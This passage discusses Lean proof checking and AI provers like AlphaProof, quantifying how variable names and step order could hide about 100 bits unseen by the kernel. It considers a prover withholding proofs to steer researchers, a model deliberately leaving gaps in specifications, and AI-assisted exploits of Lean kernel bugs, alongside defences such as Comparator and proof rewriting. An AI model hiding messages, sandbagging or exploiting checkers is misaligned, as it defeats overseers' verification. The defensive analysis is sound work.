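In this step, `and` is the name of a number, which hides the Lean function of the same name. `m` is the fact that this number lies between 0 and 1. `m.1` is the first half of that fact, that the number is greater than 0, and `.ne'` turns this into the fact that it is not 0. The library fact `one_sub_div` then rewrites 1 − *a*/*b* as (*b* − *a*)/*b*, which is allowed when *b* is not 0.

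The fragment can prove a small theorem of its own:

```lean
example : ∀ t : ℝ, t ∈ Set.Ioo (0 : ℝ) 1 → 1 - 1 / t = (t - 1) / t :=
  fun and m => by rw [one_sub_div m.1.ne']
```

A person would probably have written the proof like this:

```lean
example : ∀ t : ℝ, t ∈ Set.Ioo (0 : ℝ) 1 → 1 - 1 / t = (t - 1) / t :=
  fun x hx => by rw [one_sub_div hx.1.ne']
```

The kernel treats the two proofs as the same because it identifies a variable by position, so `m` and `hx` both become "the variable introduced last". Lean stores the names for display, but the kernel ignores them when it compares terms. Anyone could rename the variables in the full Putnam proof in the same way, as long as they change every use of a name and avoid names that the step needs for something else.

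Besides choosing names, an author can add comments, choose between library facts that would both work, and prove independent steps in any order, and the proof will still pass the check. It can also contain steps that serve no purpose. In the discussion thread started by Wieser (2024), *IMO results from Google DeepMind*, Floris van Doorn pointed out that AlphaProof begins one Olympiad solution with induction on the number 12, which it writes as `(10)+2`. It solves the whole problem in the base case, leaving only a trivial induction step. Van Doorn also found `(u<|@@↑(( (-a ))))` where `u (-a)` would have worked.

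AlphaProof's training did little to encourage tidy proofs. Each tactic reduced its reward by one point, which encouraged proofs with few tactics but did not penalise clutter inside a tactic. Kevin Lacker, another participant, compared the result to the pointless moves that AlphaGo, a Go program, would make once it was sure to win.

Changing the software, by contrast, can change the result. In a later thread that Wieser opened, Timothy Chow reported that one of the published proofs failed when he tried it. A tactic it uses had changed since AlphaProof wrote the proof, so the same text no longer produced a complete term for the kernel to check. The proof still works in the older version of Lean, which the paper identifies.

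### How much can an author put in the names?

Suppose that a proof introduces 20 variables and the author picks each name from a list of 32. There are

32²⁰ = (2⁵)²⁰ = 2¹⁰⁰

possible combinations, so the names can hold 100 bits of information that the check does not constrain. If the 32 names stood for the letters of the alphabet, a space and five punctuation marks, the author could spell out a 20-character message without affecting the verdict. If all 20 variables are in use at once and need different names, the number of combinations falls to 32 × 31 × … × 13, or about 89 bits. Ten independent steps can also go in 10! = 3,628,800 different orders, which adds almost 22 bits.

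A hundred bits could record 14 favourite animals at 7 bits each, but less than a tenth of the earlier list of 200 capitals. A long proof, or a collection of a million short ones, could hold much more.

These figures are upper limits. An author who names half the variables `and` out of habit, and picks evenly among the other 31 names for the rest, puts only about 70 bits into 20 names. Most of those bits would probably be noise. There is no sign that AlphaProof hid anything in its variable names, and the count shows only that the kernel would not have detected a message hidden there.

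Readers can use these free choices to guess at a proof's author, though not very reliably. Kim Morrison, a Lean developer, thought AlphaProof's strange syntax looked more like the work of a system that had learned by self-play against Lean than of Gemini after reading human proofs. That was a reasonable guess about the final stage of training. But nobody could have worked out from the proofs that the text in AlphaProof's pretraining was code and mathematics, which Hubert and colleagues later revealed.

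### Valid, intended and ignorant

Three claims about a prover's work are easy to confuse, but each needs its own evidence: that the proof is valid, that the statement matches what people meant, and that the prover lacks knowledge of the world.

| Claim | Evidence that bears on it | What an accepted proof adds |
|---|---|---|
| The proof is valid | The kernel's verdict, the list of axioms, a second checker | Nearly everything |
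| The statement says what people meant | An expert's reading of the statement and its definitions | Very little, though a surprisingly easy proof can be a warning |
| The prover lacks world knowledge | Its training text, its starting weights, and test questions before and after brief retraining | Nothing, unless the proof contains a fact about the world |

The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* gives examples of valid proofs of misleading statements. Somebody can define a complicated formula unrelated to the Riemann hypothesis, call it `TheRiemannHypothesis` and prove it. Lean also lets users replace the standard definitions of the natural numbers and their operations, so a theorem that looks exactly like Fermat's Last Theorem may be about something else. According to the guide, a Lean expert should therefore confirm that the statement matches the claim.

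A proof is better evidence of what a prover knows than of what it doesn't know. If a proof defines `donuts_per_dozen` as 12, the prover has probably encountered that fact somewhere. A proof that uses only `a`, `b` and `h₁` doesn't show whether the prover knows anything about doughnuts. Even a million such proofs would not help much, because a prover rarely has reason to mention doughnuts when proving an inequality.

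### If the proof is checked, why does the prover's knowledge matter?

One could reply that none of this matters, because people invented proof checking so that they would not have to know anything about a proof's author. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) puts this position into practice. No person reads the proofs, and trust depends on the kernel and the statement. The reviewer checks only whether the proof passed and whether the statement is the intended one.

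*Keel* (2026) shows that machine-checked proofs can be trusted even when the models that helped write them know a great deal about the world. Keel checks small programs that run inside the Linux operating system. Its developers used Claude Code and Gemini 4 Argon to help write the Lean proofs that it is sound, leaks no memory and finishes in a predictable time. Both models know about people and computers, but Lean checks every proof, so the developers do not rely on either model for correctness, and using models without that knowledge would not have made the theorems more certain.

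The reply is most convincing when people fix the statement in advance and use only the checker's verdict. Rute (2025) proposed a checker for this purpose, in which one party writes a reference theorem and an untrusted agent supplies the proof. A tool called Comparator now does this, and *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a benchmark of open problems, uses it to judge submissions. The model and Comparator run in separate sealed software environments without network access. Comparator checks that the submission proves the identical statement, that every definition behind the statement is unchanged and that the proof uses only permitted axioms. It then passes the whole proof through the kernel again, because a submission can switch off the kernel's check while Lean compiles it.

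With this arrangement, a person could destroy the proof and read only "yes" or "no". Morrison thought that even this would be very useful to a mathematician who needs to check a smaller claim before building on it. An old objection from AI alignment research is that alignment researchers would gain little from this, because they rarely know exactly which theorem they want and spend most of their time working that out. A system that suggested theorems would be more useful to them, but they would have to read its output, as in Hobson's search.

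Even if the prover can only answer yes or no, it can withhold a proof on purpose. Over 1,000 provable claims, it could produce any pattern of 1,000 answers, steering researchers away from some ideas and towards others. The time it takes to answer could also carry information, unless people release every answer after the same delay. To exploit either the answers or their timing, the prover would need some idea of what the researchers will do next. The prover's ignorance therefore adds a little protection, though probably not enough to justify using a much weaker prover.

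### When the model writes the statement

The reply is much weaker if the model also writes the specification. Suppose a company asks a model for a sorting program and a proof that it works, and the model writes a specification that requires only that the output be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and the kernel will accept the proof. A proper specification would also require the output to contain the same items as the input.

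A prover without world knowledge might leave out that condition by accident, but one with knowledge of how people review code could deliberately leave out whichever condition reviewers are least likely to notice is missing. Even the best translators into Lean make some mistakes, so a deliberate one would not stand out. Dalrymple and colleagues also stress how hard it is to write a specification without a substantial gap between what people specify and what they intend. This is a problem for guaranteed-safe AI whoever writes the specification, but a model with knowledge of the readers can exploit the gap.

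A model that writes only part of a statement can still make the whole statement worthless. In some Olympiad problems, the task is to find all the numbers that meet a condition. Wieser says that AlphaProof's version of such a problem had a blank for the answer, with safeguards against filling it with anything that changed the equation's type. But an answer of the right type can still be useless. For example, "the set of all numbers that meet the condition" is correct by definition, so Lean would accept it at once.

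Proofs about machines also depend on assumptions that the proof checker's kernel cannot check. In *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon*, part of the chain from specification to chip design relies on tools other than Lean, because no general program exists for importing hardware designs into Lean. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* notes that the proofs behind this small, secure operating system no longer apply if a cosmic ray changes the computer's memory. A model that knows about hardware is more likely to find an assumption that someone can break.

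### When the checker is wrong

The reply also depends on the checker working, and in 2026 people found several bugs in Lean's kernel, often with help from AI. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* describes one that Patrick Hulin discovered with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. The bug let a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel make the kernel accept a proof of any statement, but it did not affect Comparator.

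A few days later, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about repeatedly halving a number if it is even, or tripling it and adding 1 if it is odd. The disproof contained no `sorry`. In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, skybrian quotes the Lean developers' explanation that it exploited a bug in how the kernel handled a certain kind of definition. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the exploit to a short proof of `False`, and the developers pushed a fix an hour after his report.

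The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0 (2026-09-14)* reports that the September release fixed three more such problems that people had found by using AI to attack the kernel. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) adds that an OpenAI agent had used one of them to write two different proofs of `False`.

World knowledge probably helps with some of these attacks more than others. Running a malicious program beside the kernel takes some understanding of software. The bug behind the Collatz "disproof" lay in the kernel's treatment of definitions, which a prover could explore without knowing that computers exist, and expert iteration would reward it for finding such a bug. A better defence against that kind of attack is a second kernel written by other people, because a false proof would pass only if both kernels had the same bug. Comparator used only the official kernel when the Lean Language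 Reference described it, so it might not catch a bug in that kernel. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presents an independent checker that can handle all of Mathlib and takes only 20 to 50% longer than the official kernel.

### When people read the proofs

A proof's comments, names, order of argument and choice of emphasis can influence its readers in ways that a checker's verdict cannot.

Developers can reduce this influence by rewriting every proof into a standard form before anyone sees it. A program like those used to clean training data could delete the comments, rename the variables `v1`, `v2` and so on, and sort independent steps by a fixed rule. In the earlier example, this would remove all 100 bits from the names and all 22 from the order of the steps.

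The choice of argument is much harder to standardise. A program could look for the shortest proof of each theorem, but finding it may be as hard as proving the theorem. In Wieser's 2024 thread, Jason Gross gave the example of Fermat's Last Theorem for numbers up to 10¹⁰⁰, which somebody could in principle prove by checking every case. Shortening that proof to the length of the actual proof of the theorem would be about as hard as proving Fermat's Last Theorem.

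Rewriting a proof also reveals nothing about the prover's weights, because the rewriting program receives only the proof. A prover that lacks world knowledge and a general-purpose model might produce files that become identical once the program renames the variables. Nor does rewriting change the weights. Renaming `and` to `v1` in AlphaProof's output leaves all 3 billion of them unchanged. Rewriting can also destroy evidence, since an auditor could have learned something about the prover from a name such as `donuts_per_dozen` that can't be learned from `v7`. Anyone who rewrites proofs for safety should therefore keep the originals for the people who test the prover.
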